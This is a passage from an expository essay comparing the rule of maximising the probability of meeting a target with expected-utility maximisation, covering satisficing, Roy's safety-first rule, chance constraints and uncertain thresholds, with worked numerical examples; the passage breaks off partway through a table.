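The agent often doesn't choose the requirements. A contractor may receive a specification with forty clauses and a completion date, but nothing about how bad it would be to break one clause, whether breaking two would be worse, or what finishing a month early would be worth. To maximise expected utility, the contractor would have to make up those numbers. To calculate the probability of satisfying the specification, the contractor needs only the specification and the probabilities of the uncertain events.

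The same argument applies when several people agree on the requirements but not on the utilities. In *The Optimality of Satisficing Solutions*, Hansson and Mayer (1988) imagine generals who give different weights to equipment losses, danger to civilians and the proximity of journalists when they judge a battle plan. Two such generals could still agree that a plan must capture a bridge by Friday and lose no more than ten vehicles. If they also agree on the probabilities, they will agree about which plan is most likely to meet both requirements.

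People who can't state their utilities may still have them. Hansson and Mayer say that an observer can work out someone's utilities from their choices. In one of their examples, a person chooses between a guaranteed 55-move solution to a problem and a coin flip between a 10-move solution and a 90-move one. If the 10-move solution is worth 1 and the 90-move solution 0, the coin flip is worth 0.5, so a person who chooses the guaranteed solution must value it at 0.5 or more. Repeating the question with different odds would narrow the range.

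This is a good reply to a contractor who could ask the client a few more questions. It is less useful when the requirements come from a building code whose writers aren't available, or from two generals who would give different answers. With the generals, the observer would have two utility functions and would still need a way to combine them.

A more serious problem is that maximising the probability of success can mean choosing a plan that everyone involved thinks is worse. Suppose two business partners require a project to finish on time and within budget. Plan X does so with probability 0.8 and plan Y with probability 0.7. One partner likes Y because it would finish earlier, and the other because it would cost less. Each values a success with Y at 12, a success with X at 10 and any failure at 0. Plan Y then has an expected utility of 8.4 for both partners, compared with 8 for plan X,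 but the probability criterion favours X because it is more likely to succeed.

So the argument requires both that the partners disagree about utilities in general and that the agent has no good evidence that they would all give up some reliability for the same better result. A contractor who knows only the specification may lack such evidence, but the partners themselves have it.

It may help to separate the procedure an agent should use from what makes a decision right. Clausen and Cantwell (2007) draw this distinction for engineering safety factors in *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules*. An engineer who expects a beam to carry 5 tonnes, for example, might apply a safety factor of 2 and design it to carry 10. Clausen and Cantwell conclude that such rules are decision methods, not criteria of rightness. One could defend the probability criterion in the same way, as a sensible procedure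 for a contractor who has a specification but not the client's utilities, even if the best plan is the one with the highest expected utility for the client. This defence is weaker because it no longer applies once the contractor learns enough about what the client wants.

### Aims stated as targets

People and organisations also often state their aims as targets. A firm might plan to make at least $100,000 this year, or a charity to house at least 200 families. Simon called such targets aspiration levels, and a result is satisfactory if it reaches them.

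Charnes and Cooper's P model maximises the probability of reaching a level of profit that the firm regards as satisfactory. Charnes and Kirby (1965), in *Some Special P-Models in Chance-Constrained Programming*, explain why someone might want this. The E model, which maximises expected value instead, can select a plan with a very high expected profit but only a small chance of earning that much. The P model might select a plan with a lower expected profit but a high chance of reaching the satisfactory level.

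Suppose one product has a 0.1 chance of earning $2 million, another has a 0.9 chance of earning $150,000, and each otherwise earns nothing. Their expected profits are $200,000 and $135,000, so the E model selects the first product. With a target of $100,000, the P model selects the second because it is more likely to meet the target.

Charnes and Kirby say that individuals and firms often prefer the second kind of gamble, and that the P model was meant to help analyse this behaviour. That is a reason to study the model, but the preference is weak evidence that people maximise the probability of reaching a target, because someone for whom each extra dollar matters less than the one before would make the same choice. If utility is the square root of profit, for example, the first product has an expected utility of about 141 and the second about 349.

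The two explanations differ on outcomes above the target. Charnes and Kirby point out that exceeding the target brings no benefit in the P model, so many different plans can tie for best. Suppose a firm with a target of $100,000 compares two plans that both depend on whether demand is high or low.

| | High demand | Low demand |
|---|---|---|
| Plan C | $100,000 | $20,000 |
| Plan D | $300,000 | $60,000 |

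Both plans reach the target if demand is high and miss it otherwise, so the P model treats them as equally good. Yet D earns three times as much whatever happens, and it is hard to believe that any firm would be indifferent between them. The firm can avoid choosing C by using expected profit to break ties, but it would then be admitting that profit above the target matters. If that profit matters enough to break a tie, it is hard to see why it would never be worth a 0.001 lower chance of reaching the target.

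A defender can answer that the firm should change the target if it cares about larger profits. Charnes and Kirby also let the planner add a separate chance constraint on profit. For example, the firm could maximise its chance of making $100,000 while requiring at least a 0.99 chance of avoiding a loss. These changes can bring the model closer to what the firm wants, but each new profit level adds another sharp cutoff. The case for maximising the probability of success is strongest when missing the cutoff has a real consequence, such as a bank calling in a loan if profit falls below $100,000. If the firm chose $100,000 because it is a round number, it should not treat a profit of $99,999 as a failure when making decisions.

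The link with Simon is looser than the word "satisficing" suggests. Simon's proposal belonged to *bounded rationality*, a theory of how people choose when their knowledge, time and ability to calculate are limited. Under this theory, people have a reason to stop looking once they have found something acceptable, so Simon's house seller can take the first offer above $15,000. Rakow (2010), in *Risk, uncertainty and prophet*, finds much of the same outlook in the economist Frank Knight's 1921 book, decades before Simon's papers of 1955 and 1956.

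The seller has more work to do under the P model, because she has to compare every way of selling the house (through an agent, at auction, privately) and find the one most likely to bring in $15,000. This could take as much calculation as maximising expected utility. Simon's view of aspirations supports using a target to define success, but his doubts about people's ability to calculate are therefore no reason to maximise the probability of reaching it.

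### When looking for a better option is costly

Hansson and Mayer defend accepting a good-enough option more directly. They were writing about computer programs that search for a sequence of moves to solve a problem. Many such programs guarantee the shortest solution, so they must both find it and check that no shorter one exists. For large problems, the checking takes far too long.

In one example, a general has to choose which of two colonels will draw up a battle plan. One colonel promises a brilliant and safe plan in three days. The other can produce a somewhat risky plan in less than three hours. If both plans were already available, the general would almost certainly pick the first. But the general is choosing between the colonels, and if time is short enough, the second is the better choice. When the time and effort needed to find a plan count as part of the result, the plan that would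 be best if it were already available may not be the best one to look for.

Hansson and Mayer go further and argue that even an agent with unlimited resources can't guarantee the best result if it prefers to use less computation. To find a route, the agent has to examine the steps on that route. To be sure that there isn't a better one, it has to examine other steps as well, and this extra computation makes the result worse than if it had found the same route without checking.

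The argument compares a careful search with a lucky one that examines only the right steps. An agent can't plan to search that way, because it doesn't know in advance which steps are right. It can instead compare search methods by how well they usually perform, which is what Hansson and Mayer recommend in the end.

Hansson and Mayer tested the idea on the Eight Puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles around a small grid. The program looked a fixed number of moves ahead before each move, and looking further ahead took more time. A hypothetical user cared about both the length of the solution and the time taken, and was about equally happy with 20 moves found in eight minutes and 93 moves found in four. Their system predicted how far ahead the program should look to maximise this user's expected utility. In tests on 1,000 puzzles at each level of difficulty, its choice was the best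 one 88.3% of the time. Even its worst choices fell short of the best attainable utility by less than 0.1%.

Satisficing can be the best policy when searching takes substantial time or other resources, but Hansson and Mayer reach this conclusion by maximising expected utility. Their argument doesn't show that an agent should maximise its probability of success. That would follow only if the time limit were itself a pass-or-fail requirement.

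Another of their examples comes close to this. A robot has to deliver all the packages in an office building during an eight-hour working day, and the time it spends planning its route comes out of the same eight hours. Suppose the robot has four options:

| Planning time | Delivery time | Probability of finishing within 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 hours | 0 |
| 1 hour | 6 or 7.5 hours, equally likely | 0.5 |
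| 2 hours | 5.5 hours with probability 0.9, otherwise 6.5 | 0.9 |
| 4 hours | 4.5 hours, the shortest possible | 0 |

If the only aim is to deliver everything by the end of the day, the robot should plan for two hours and then set off, even though its route may not be the shortest. Searching until it found the shortest route would make it late every time. Maximising the probability of success here means stopping the search early, because planning time counts towards the deadline. If late deliveries were only inconvenient, the robot would need to take into account how inconvenient they were.

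### Avoiding disaster first

Under Roy's safety-first rule, an investor puts avoiding disaster before everything else. The investor needs to specify a disaster level t, but not a utility for every possible amount of wealth.

Calculating the exact probability of disaster requires the whole distribution of returns. Roy's way around this was to use only the mean μ and the standard deviation σ. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability that any quantity lies k or more standard deviations from its mean is at most 1/k². If the mean is above t, the distance from the mean down to t is (μ − t)/σ standard deviations, so

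$$P(\text{result}\le t)\;\le\;\frac{\sigma^2}{(\mu-t)^2}$$

The right-hand side is smallest for the portfolio with the highest (μ − t)/σ. The same ratio gives the exact answer when returns are normally distributed, but the bound holds for any distribution with that mean and standard deviation. The bound is therefore useful to an investor who doesn't trust a more detailed forecast.

Suppose an investor with $100 counts a final wealth of $90 or less as a disaster. Portfolio S has a mean of $105 and a standard deviation of $5, while portfolio T has a mean of $110 and a standard deviation of $10.

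| | (μ − t)/σ | Chebyshev bound | Probability if returns are normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portfolio S | 3 | 0.11 | 0.001 |
| Portfolio T | 2 | 0.25 | 0.023 |

Roy's rule selects S, even though T earns more on average. The bound is much higher than the probabilities under a normal distribution, partly because Chebyshev's inequality also covers harmless results far above the mean. An investor who set the disaster level at $101 would choose T, but the bounds for both portfolios would then exceed 1, so they would give no information about the risk.

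Hanssmann (1968), in *Probability of Survival as an Investment Criterion*, applied similar reasoning to firms. If a firm needs a minimum return to survive, it seems appropriate to maximise the probability of exceeding that return. Hanssmann found that when the required return is no higher than the best expected return the firm's budget allows, the best strategy is always *efficient* in Markowitz's sense, meaning that the firm couldn't reduce its risk without lowering its expected return. If the required return is higher, the best strategy may not be efficient. This fits the earlier finding that risk helps when the threshold is above the mean.

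*A Comment on “Probability of Survival as an Investment Criterion”* pointed out that Roy had already shown how to get the same result without assuming normal returns, using only finite means and variances. This is true of the rule based on the bound, but the portfolio with the lowest bound is not always the one with the lowest probability of disaster. Portfolios S and T would keep their means and standard deviations if S ended at $90 with probability 0.1 and at about $106.67 otherwise, while T ended at $100 or $120 with equal probability. S would then lead to disaster a tenth of the time and T never would, but the ratio would still favour S. Roy's bound only limits the probability of disaster, so an investor who knows more than the mean and variance should use that knowledge.

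One reason to put avoiding disaster first is that a bankrupt firm can't make any more investments, so a calculation that covers only one year's profit leaves out most of what the firm would lose. *A stochastic investment model for a survival conscious firm* (1973) applied this idea to shrimp fishing on the Texas Gulf Coast, where a business had to make a series of irreversible purchases without knowing what they would yield. The study compared a plan that took survival into account with a simpler one that did not, and found that the simpler plan could lead to bankruptcy. A supporter of expected utility can accept this result, though, and count the lost future profits as part of the cost of bankruptcy. The example shows that survival can be very valuable, but it doesn't show that nothing else counts.

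Roumasset (2023), in *Lexicographic Ordering and Loss Aversion among Low-Income Farmers*, defends safety first on other grounds. Many people think that farmers in developing countries invest too little in modern techniques because low incomes make them especially averse to risk. Roumasset argues that explaining this with expected utility requires highly restrictive assumptions, and that the theory doesn't describe a procedure farmers could realistically follow. The alternative is "lexicographic safety first", which compares options on safety and considers other criteria only when safety doesn't decide between them, much as a dictionary orders words by their first letter before looking at the second. It is easier for a farmer to check whether a harvest would be enough to live on than to assign a utility to every possible harvest.

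But giving safety absolute priority has strange consequences. Suppose the investor can also put the $100 in a scheme that is certain to return $91. Since $91 is above the disaster level, the scheme has no risk of disaster, and Roy's rule ranks it above any portfolio with even a one-in-a-million chance of ending at $90 or less. An investor following the rule would accept a certain loss of $9 to avoid a tiny chance of losing $10.

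Chiu, Wong and Li's version requires expected final wealth to be at least the disaster level, but this doesn't prevent the problem, because $91 meets the requirement. The investor could instead decide that a one-in-a-million risk is acceptable and choose the portfolio with the highest expected return among those that meet that standard. This policy is sensible, but it uses a chance constraint rather than minimising the probability of disaster. To justify minimising that probability, the investor needs a reason to think that the remaining differences in risk are large enough, or the disaster bad enough, to outweigh everything else the portfolios offer.

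## The expected-utility view: a special case, and a translation in both directions

Several of the arguments for maximising the probability of success depended on what the successes and failures were worth. Supporters of expected utility would say this was inevitable, because they see the probability criterion as a special case of their own theory, in which the agent has a step utility of 1 at or above the threshold and 0 below it. They accept the form of the rule but object to the utility function, because outcomes rarely fall into only two classes.

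Conversely, an agent who maximises expected utility chooses exactly as if they were maximising the probability of reaching a threshold, as long as the threshold can be uncertain.

### What the axioms allow

The standard defence of expected utility starts from axioms, conditions that a rational agent's preferences between gambles should meet. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern use four. The agent can compare any two gambles, and its preferences never form a cycle. If the agent ranks three gambles from best to worst, some mixture of the best and the worst is as good as the middle one (continuity). And if the agent prefers a to b, it still prefers a when a coin flip may replace whichever it chooses with the same third gamble (independence).

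An agent who ranks gambles by their probability of success meets all four. Suppose *a* succeeds with probability 0.9 and *b* with probability 0.6. The agent picks one, then a fair coin is flipped, and if it lands tails the agent gets a third gamble instead, which succeeds with probability 0.2. Picking *a* now succeeds with probability 0.55 and picking *b* with probability 0.4, so *a* is still better.

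A chance constraint with a fixed limit fails this test, as Arzac (1974) points out in *Utility Analysis of Chance-Constrained Portfolio Selection*. For example, an investor might accept at most a 10% chance of ruin and otherwise want the highest expected wealth. Fund a is certain to leave the investor with $100. Fund b has an expected value of $200 but a 15% chance of ruin, so the investor has to choose a. If there is instead a 50% chance that the chosen fund will be replaced with a certain $100, a still gives $100, but b gives an expected $150 with a 7.5% chance of ruin, so the investor switches to b. No utility function produces both choices.

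Arzac therefore recommends working out the best portfolio for every possible limit before choosing one. Some of these portfolios are still poor choices. In Arzac's example, three portfolios have ruin probabilities of 0.35, 0.55 and 0.75 and expected wealth of 0.89, 0.97 and 1.12. An even gamble between the first and the last has the same ruin probability as the middle one, 0.55, but a higher expected wealth, 1.005. An investor who trades expected wealth against the chance of ruin at a constant rate will never choose the middle portfolio, just as no penalty for failure could make the dinner host serve the stew.

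So the probability criterion is more consistent than the chance constraint it resembles. What critics dislike is how much a step utility ignores. Take a charity that has set itself a target of vaccinating 1,000 children and can choose one of three plans:

| Plan | Children vaccinated | Average | Probability of reaching 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 950 for certain | 950 | 0 |
| Improved | 999 for certain | 999 | 0 |
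| Gamble | 1,900 or none, equally likely | 950 | 0.5 |

Under the probability criterion, the charity gambles, even though the steady plan has the same average and no risk. It is also indifferent between the steady plan and the improved one, which would certainly reach 49 more children. The criterion treats vaccinating 999 children the same as vaccinating none, and 1,000 the same as 1,900. A charity that valued each extra child vaccinated equally, or slightly less than the one before, would choose the improved plan.

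The rule does have a modest safeguard. If one decision is at least as likely as another to exceed any given level, it is at least as likely to exceed the threshold, so the agent may rank the two equally but never ranks it lower. However, a decision that the agent ranks higher may be less likely to exceed some other level. For example, the gamble scores higher than the improved plan but is less likely to reach 500 children. *Safety Third* (2015) notes that the probability of exceeding one chosen level puts all portfolios in order, whereas many pairs of portfolios can't be ordered by comparing them at every level.

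### Safety first and expected utility

Economists debated in the 1970s whether Roy's safety-first rule belongs to expected utility theory. In *Safety First: An Expected Utility Principle*, Levy and Sarnat (1972) argued that it does. They connected Roy's rule to the mean-variance rule, under which an investor considers only the mean and variance of a portfolio's return. The link is the same one Hanssmann found for firms. If at least one portfolio has a mean return above the disaster level t, the portfolio with the highest (μ − t)/σ is efficient.

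In their 1974 *Comment*, Nicolas Gressis and William Remaley contrasted Roy's aim with Markowitz's and raised the problem of the certain $91: if a riskless asset pays more than the disaster level, a safety-first investor won't buy any risky securities. Levy and Sarnat conceded this in their *Reply* (1974) and said their original paper had not explicitly analysed such extreme cases.

*Safety—First Models Based on Sample Statistics* (Atwood, Watts and Helmers, 1985) describes a similar boundary found by Pyle and Turnovsky. If the mean and variance fully determine each portfolio's distribution, as they do for normal returns, a suitable expected-utility model gives the same portfolio as safety first. The two agree only if the investor can't borrow or lend at a riskless rate.

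These results seem to clash with the simple proof that the probability criterion is expected utility with a step utility function, because the economists had a narrower theory in mind. Robison (1994), in *Expanding the Set of Expected Utility and Mean Standard Deviation Consistent Models*, says that the generally accepted model assumes a smooth utility function and diminishing marginal utility, and that safety-first models don't fit it. Utility functions with a jump don't fit it either.

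The riskless asset shows why smoothness matters. An investor with a smooth, concave utility function will put at least a little money into an asset with a higher expected return than the riskless one, because a small enough stake adds more in expected return than it costs in risk. An investor with a step utility is already certain to get the maximum utility of 1 and has nothing to gain. Both investors satisfy the axioms, so the disagreement is about which utility function is plausible. (The proof covers the probability of disaster itself, not Roy's ratio, which can rank portfolios differently.)

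### Deriving the probability from the costs

If the costs of success and failure are known, an agent can often work out how much reliability is worth paying for. A shop has to order stock before it knows how many units its customers will want. Each unit of unmet demand costs the shop $9, and each unsold unit costs $1. Suppose it has already decided to order q units and is considering one more. With demand D, the extra unit saves $9 if D is greater than q and wastes $1 otherwise, so it is worth ordering as long as

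$$9\,P(D>q)\;>\;1\cdot P(D\le q)$$

The two sides balance when P(D ≤ q) = 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9. The shop should therefore order enough to meet all demand with probability 0.9, whatever the distribution of demand. If demand is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 100, it should order 90 units, at an average cost of $45. Ordering 100 units would meet demand for certain but cost $49.50 on average.

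*Chance-Constrained Equivalents of Some Stochastic Programming Problems* proves that many problems of minimising an expected loss, including many inventory and scheduling problems, have equivalents of this kind. This is not clear support for chance constraints, because the shop calculated 0.9 from its costs, not from a judgement about how reliable a good shop should be, and the number changes when the costs do. If unsold units cost $3 each, the right probability is 9/12 = 0.75 and the right order is 75 units, with an average cost of $112.50. A manager who knew only the rule "meet demand 90% of the time" would still order 90 units, at an average cost of $125.10.

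Hogan, Morris and Thompson (1981), in *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming*, compare chance constraints with *stochastic programming with recourse*. In that method, the expected cost includes the cost of correcting a failure, such as the extra $9 it might take to get a missing unit from another supplier. They build on a distinction between mathematical and economic equivalence, and argue that moving between the two kinds of model loses much of the practical usefulness. After reviewing applications, they find little evidence that people used chance constraints with the necessary care, and call the method "seriously deficient as a modeling technique".

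One deficiency of chance constraints and the probability criterion is that they ignore the size of a shortage. Suppose two delivery contracts each meet demand with probability 0.9. When the first fails, the shop is one unit short, and when the second fails, it is 50 units short. The average cost of shortages is 0.1 × $9 = $0.90 under the first contract and 0.1 × 50 × $9 = $45 under the second, yet both methods rate the contracts equally. The level of 0.9 was right for choosing an order size only because the calculation had already allowed for the size of each shortage.

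The verdict seems fair for the shop, which knows its costs. It is harder to apply to the contractor, who has a forty-clause specification and doesn't know what breaking a clause would cost. When someone can supply the price of a correction, using that price is better than setting a probability.

### Turning expected utility into a probability

So far the probability criterion has been a special case of expected utility. *Expected Utility Without Utility* (Castagnoli and Li Calzi, 1996) reverses this relationship by letting the threshold be uncertain.

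Let X be the outcome of a decision and T the threshold, and suppose that learning X would tell the agent nothing about T. The decision succeeds if X is at least T. To find the probability of success, take each possible outcome x, multiply its probability by the probability that x is good enough, and add up the results:

$$P(X\ge T)=\sum_x P(X=x)\,P(T\le x)$$

If we define U(x) = P(T ≤ x), the sum becomes the expected value of U(X). An agent who maximises the probability of reaching T therefore maximises expected utility with this U.

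The argument also works in reverse. Any utility function with a best and a worst value can be rescaled, without changing any choice, so that the worst outcome has utility 0 and the best has utility 1. If there are finitely many outcomes, let R be a random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and let T be the worst outcome whose utility is at least R. An outcome x reaches T exactly when R is no higher than U(x), which has probability U(x). Since the draw has nothing to do with the decision, T is independent of X. Maximising expected utility therefore means maximising the probability of reaching T.

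For example, a firm is designing a lamp for a customer who hasn't said how long its battery must last. The firm thinks the customer needs 10 hours with probability 0.7 and 15 hours with probability 0.3. Design A's battery will last 10 hours for certain. Design B is untested, and its battery will last 5, 10 or 15 hours with probabilities 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5.

| Customer needs | Probability | Chance that A is good enough | Chance that B is good enough |
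|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 15 hours | 0.3 | 0 | 0.5 |
| **Overall** | | **0.7** | **0.64** |

Battery lives of 5, 10 and 15 hours have utilities of 0, 0.7 and 1. Design A has an expected utility of 0.7, and B has 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.64. These equal the designs' probabilities of meeting the customer's requirement, so the firm should choose A even though B lasts longer on average (11 hours). If the firm knew that the customer needed 15 hours, it would choose B.

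The same method works for the dinner, with utilities of 0 for a failure, 10 for turkey and 30 for beef. The host draws a number uniformly at random between 0 and 30 and counts the evening as a success only if the dinner's utility is at least that number. Turkey then succeeds with probability 0.5 × 10/30 ≈ 0.17 and beef with probability 0.2 × 30/30 = 0.2, so the host chooses beef, as when maximising expected utility. The host is still following the probability criterion, but with one more parameter (the number drawn) and one more constraint (that the dinner's utility is at least that number).

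Bordley and LiCalzi (2000), in *Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions*, extended the result to agents who have to form their own probabilities. Leonard Savage had proved that an agent whose preferences meet certain axioms acts as if it had both a probability for every event and a bounded utility function. Bordley and LiCalzi observe that Savage's theorem guarantees a function U with certain mathematical properties, but that U can be interpreted equally well as a utility function or as the distribution of an uncertain target. We can't tell from the agent's choices which description is right. LiCalzi (1998), in *A Language for the Construction of Preferences under Uncertainty*, calls the two procedures observationally equivalent and uses the equation U(x) = P(T ≤ x), where T is the target, to translate between them. For example, the utility of 100 euros is the probability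 that the agent's target is no more than 100 euros.

Utilities were already probabilities in one sense. In questions like Hansson and Mayer's, the utility of x is the probability p that makes the agent indifferent between x and a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst outcome otherwise. The new step is to treat p as the probability that x is good enough.

In this translation, the agent's attitude to risk depends on where the target is likely to lie. If the target is equally likely to lie anywhere in the range of outcomes, utility is a straight line, and the agent maximises the average. If low targets are more likely than high ones, each extra dollar is less likely than the one before to turn failure into success, so utility is concave and the agent avoids risk. If the target probably lies close to some central value, utility is S-shaped, and the agent avoids risk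 above that value and seeks it below. The step utility is the extreme case in which the agent knows the target exactly.

### What the uncertain threshold might be

For the lamp maker, T is a fact about a customer, but it is harder to say what T is for someone choosing between two holidays. Castagnoli and Li Calzi offer three interpretations. T might be what the agent would get by walking away from the decision, as a gambler could leave the casino and invest in shares. It might be a level of ruin that the agent knows only roughly. Or it might be what someone in the agent's position could fairly expect. They admit that none of these interpretations fully convinces them, but they find the three more illuminating than the usual explanations of utility.

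Ali Abbas and James Matheson prefer not to interpret U as a belief. They use much of the same mathematics in *Normative target-based decision making* (2005) and an earlier working paper, but the working paper keeps beliefs about events separate from preferences between results.

Their caution seems right whenever T doesn't correspond to a real event. The lamp maker can telephone the customer, and the answer should change the design. The firm's probabilities depend on evidence, and the firm can be wrong about them. No such enquiry can establish whether a beach holiday reaches the traveller's threshold, unless the traveller has a real requirement in mind and is unsure what it takes to meet it. Without such a requirement, the probabilities only restate what the traveller prefers.

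The distinction matters when several people decide together. Bordley and LiCalzi imagine company executives discussing the lowest acceptable profit before tax. One puts it between 8% and 12%, another between 9% and 11%, and a third between 10% and 14%. If they are all estimating the same thing, such as the profit the company needs to survive, they can compare evidence, and averaging their probabilities is reasonable. If each is describing a personal ambition, there is no shared fact to estimate. A utility function looks the same in both cases, so Bordley and LiCalzi think that talking about targets makes it easier to notice which kind of disagreement the group has.

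When each person has their own target, a group of two could count an outcome as a success only if it satisfies both people. If the targets are independent, the group's utility function is then the product of the individual ones, so an outcome that satisfies one person with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.9 satisfies both with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The group could instead require the outcome to satisfy at least one person, which would give a probability of 1 − 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.98. Someone still has to decide which rule is fair, because the translation doesn't determine that.

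### When the threshold depends on the outcome

The proof assumed that learning the outcome would tell the agent nothing about the threshold. Without this assumption, the chance that an outcome x is good enough may depend on how x came about, in which case a single number U(x) can't represent that chance.

Bordley and LiCalzi illustrate the problem with an example about investment returns and inflation. Suppose inflation is equally likely to be high or low, and an investor needs a return of 8% if it is high and 2% if it is low.

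| | High inflation | Low inflation | Probability of meeting the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 8% | 2% | |
| Portfolio M | 9% | 3% | 1 |
| Portfolio N | 3% | 9% | 0.5 |

Portfolios M and N each return 3% or 9% with equal probability, so any utility function of the return alone gives them the same expected utility. With U(x) = P(T ≤ x), where T is the target, a 3% return has utility 0.5 and a 9% return has utility 1, so both portfolios have expected utility 0.75. But M always meets the target, while N meets it only half the time.

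There are two ways to repair the translation. One is to let the utility of a return depend on inflation, so that a 3% return has utility 1 when inflation is low and 0 when it is high. This is still expected utility in the general form u(d, w). The other is to measure returns after inflation. If high inflation is 7% and low inflation is 1%, the investor needs a real return of about 1% in either case. M's real return is about 2% in both cases, while N's is about −4% or 8%, depending on inflation. Because the target no longer varies with the outcome, an ordinary utility function of the real return works again.

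Dependence between a prospect and the target can even reverse a ranking that would otherwise seem indisputable. De Santis, Fantozzi and Spizzichino (2013), in *Relations Between Stochastic Orderings and generalized Stochastic Precedence*, construct an example from five independent draws from the same distribution. The target is the smaller of the first two draws. Prospect X pays the larger of the first two, and prospect Y pays the largest of the other three. Y is more likely than X to exceed any given level, since it is the best of three draws instead of two. Yet X can never fall short of the target, whereas Y falls short whenever the first two draws are the two highest of the five, which has probability 1/10. An agent who cares only about meeting the target should therefore choose X.

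People also adjust their targets to their prospects. Someone with a promising job offer expects more from the year than someone with a poor one. Bordley and LiCalzi show that this can be harmless. Suppose the adjusted target lies part of the way from the original target T* to the actual outcome:

$$T=aX+(1-a)T^*,\qquad 0\le a<1$$

Then X reaches T exactly when it reaches T*, because the adjustment never moves the target past the outcome. So the agent can use the original target.

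If the agent can lower the target by choosing an unambitious decision, the target is no longer a parameter, because the agent can influence it. Taking a dull job, for example, might reduce what a person hopes for, and so raise the probability of meeting those hopes without making the job any better. Treating such a target as a parameter would repeat the dinner planner's mistake of deciding that a guest won't come.

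### Separate thresholds for separate qualities

Many decisions have outcomes with several qualities, such as the price, location and facilities of a house. In *On Equivalent Target-Oriented Formulations for Multiattribute Utility*, Tsetlin and Winkler (2006) prove that the utility of such an outcome can't always be expressed as the probability that every quality reaches its own uncertain threshold.

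The difficulty arises with things that can replace one another. Suppose a hiker can carry a phone, a radio or both to call for help. Carrying neither is worth 0, carrying either one alone is worth 0.8, and carrying both is worth 1. If these values were the probabilities of reaching two thresholds, one for each device, the hiker could do without the radio with probability 0.8, because carrying only the phone is worth 0.8. The same is true of doing without the phone. The hiker could then do without both with probability at least 0.8 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. But carrying neither is worth 0, so no pair of thresholds fits.

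Defining success as having a device that works solves the hiker's problem. Suppose the phone and the radio each work with probability 0.8, and at least one of them always works. The probabilities of success then match the hiker's utilities. Engineers use the same idea to calculate the reliability of machines, some of which need all their parts while others need only one of several. *Multiattribute Preference Analysis with Performance Targets* uses this comparison to find utility functions for decisions with several aims.

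Bordley and LiCalzi suggest combining requirements in more complicated ways. A house might be worth buying if its price is reasonable, or if it has both a good location and adequate facilities. If these conditions hold independently with probabilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.8, the house is worth buying with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.76.

Tsetlin and Winkler show that even a more flexible approach, in which utility depends on which targets the outcome meets, can't reproduce every utility function. It can reproduce some well-known classes. An agent can always use a single threshold for the whole outcome by ranking all the combinations from worst to best and applying the original theorem. But the agent then has to compare every combination of price, location and facilities, and avoiding that work was much of the appeal of separate targets.

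### Setting a target for someone else

Managers often give their staff fixed targets, which can lead to bad choices even when everyone agrees on the probabilities. Suppose an executive wants the highest expected profit. Project F will earn anything from $20,000 to $100,000, and project G anything from $50,000 to $60,000, with all amounts in each range equally likely. F earns $60,000 on average and G earns $55,000. If the executive sets a target of $52,000, F meets it with probability 0.6 and G with probability 0.8, so a manager who cares only about the target chooses G.

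Abbas and Matheson's solution is the *aspiration equivalent*, the level that a gamble meets or exceeds with a probability equal to the gamble's expected utility, when utilities are scaled from 0 to 1. In their main numerical example, a risk-averse decision-maker faces a gamble that pays between $0 and $200, with amounts near $100 most likely. The gamble's expected utility is about 0.9. The decision-maker would accept about $77 for certain in place of the gamble, and the aspiration equivalent is about $44, because the gamble pays at least that much with probability 0.9.

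The executive's utility runs from 0 at no profit to 1 at $100,000, so F has an expected utility of 0.6 and G has 0.55. Their aspiration equivalents are $52,000 and $54,500. If the manager has to reach $52,000 with F but $54,500 with G, the probabilities of success are 0.6 and 0.55, so the manager chooses F, as the executive would wish.

Abbas and Matheson describe this as a win-win for the executive and the manager. But the executive needs each project's expected utility to set its target, and once she has those figures she could simply tell the manager which project to choose. The method is more useful for explaining a decision to people used to working with targets than for making the decision.

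The executive could also make the threshold uncertain by announcing that, after the manager has chosen, she will draw the target at random from all amounts between $0 and $100,000. F would then succeed with probability 0.6 and G with probability 0.55, so the manager would choose F, the project with the higher expected profit. The executive wouldn't have to evaluate either project.

### A known threshold or an uncertain one

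Both criteria multiply the probability of each outcome by a number between 0 and 1 and add up the results. We therefore cannot use the axioms to show that either maximising a probability of success or maximising expected utility is irrational in itself. The remaining dispute is about whether a particular agent's threshold is fixed and known.

The threshold is sometimes sharp. The gambler owed the loan shark exactly $100. Bordley and LiCalzi contrast government contractors, who frequently have exact specifications, with commercial firms, which usually have to guess what their customers require. The charity that wanted to vaccinate 1,000 children probably has no sharp threshold. If it can't explain why 999 would be a failure, it would do better to spread its threshold over a range. The wider the range, the closer it comes to maximising the average number vaccinated.

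How much uncertainty does it take to change a decision? Take the earlier normal example, in which A had a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 2, and B a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 8. Let the threshold be normally distributed too, with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of s, and independent of the outcome. The probability of success is a special case of a formula that De Santis and colleagues give:

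$$P(X\ge T)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu-3}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+s^2}}\right)$$

| Standard deviation of the threshold | A succeeds | B succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.933 | 0.809 |
| 2 | 0.856 | 0.802 |
| 3.08 | 0.793 | 0.793 |
| 5 | 0.711 | 0.771 |
| 10 | 0.616 | 0.708 |

An agent who knows the threshold is 3, or knows it to within a couple of units, should choose A. One who thinks it is around 3, give or take 5, should choose B, because the threshold may well be higher than A can reach.

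An agent's requirements can also become less certain the further ahead it looks. Bordley and LiCalzi model this by letting the average target drift at random, so that its variance grows by the same amount each year. Suppose the threshold is exactly 3 today and each year's drift has a standard deviation of 1. The threshold then has a variance of k after k years. A and B are equally likely to succeed when this variance is 9.5, so an agent that must commit now should choose A for a result due within nine years and B for a result due in ten years or more.

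## Counting both success and size, and what people do in experiments

An agent can have a sharp threshold and still care how far above or below it the outcome falls. Suppose a bank will call in a firm's loan if this year's profit is below $100,000, and the firm must choose one of three projects.

| Project | Profit if it succeeds | Profit if it fails | Probability of success | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
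| Repair contract | $110,000 | $0 | 0.95 | $104,500 |
| New shop | $130,000 | $90,000 | 0.9 | $126,000 |
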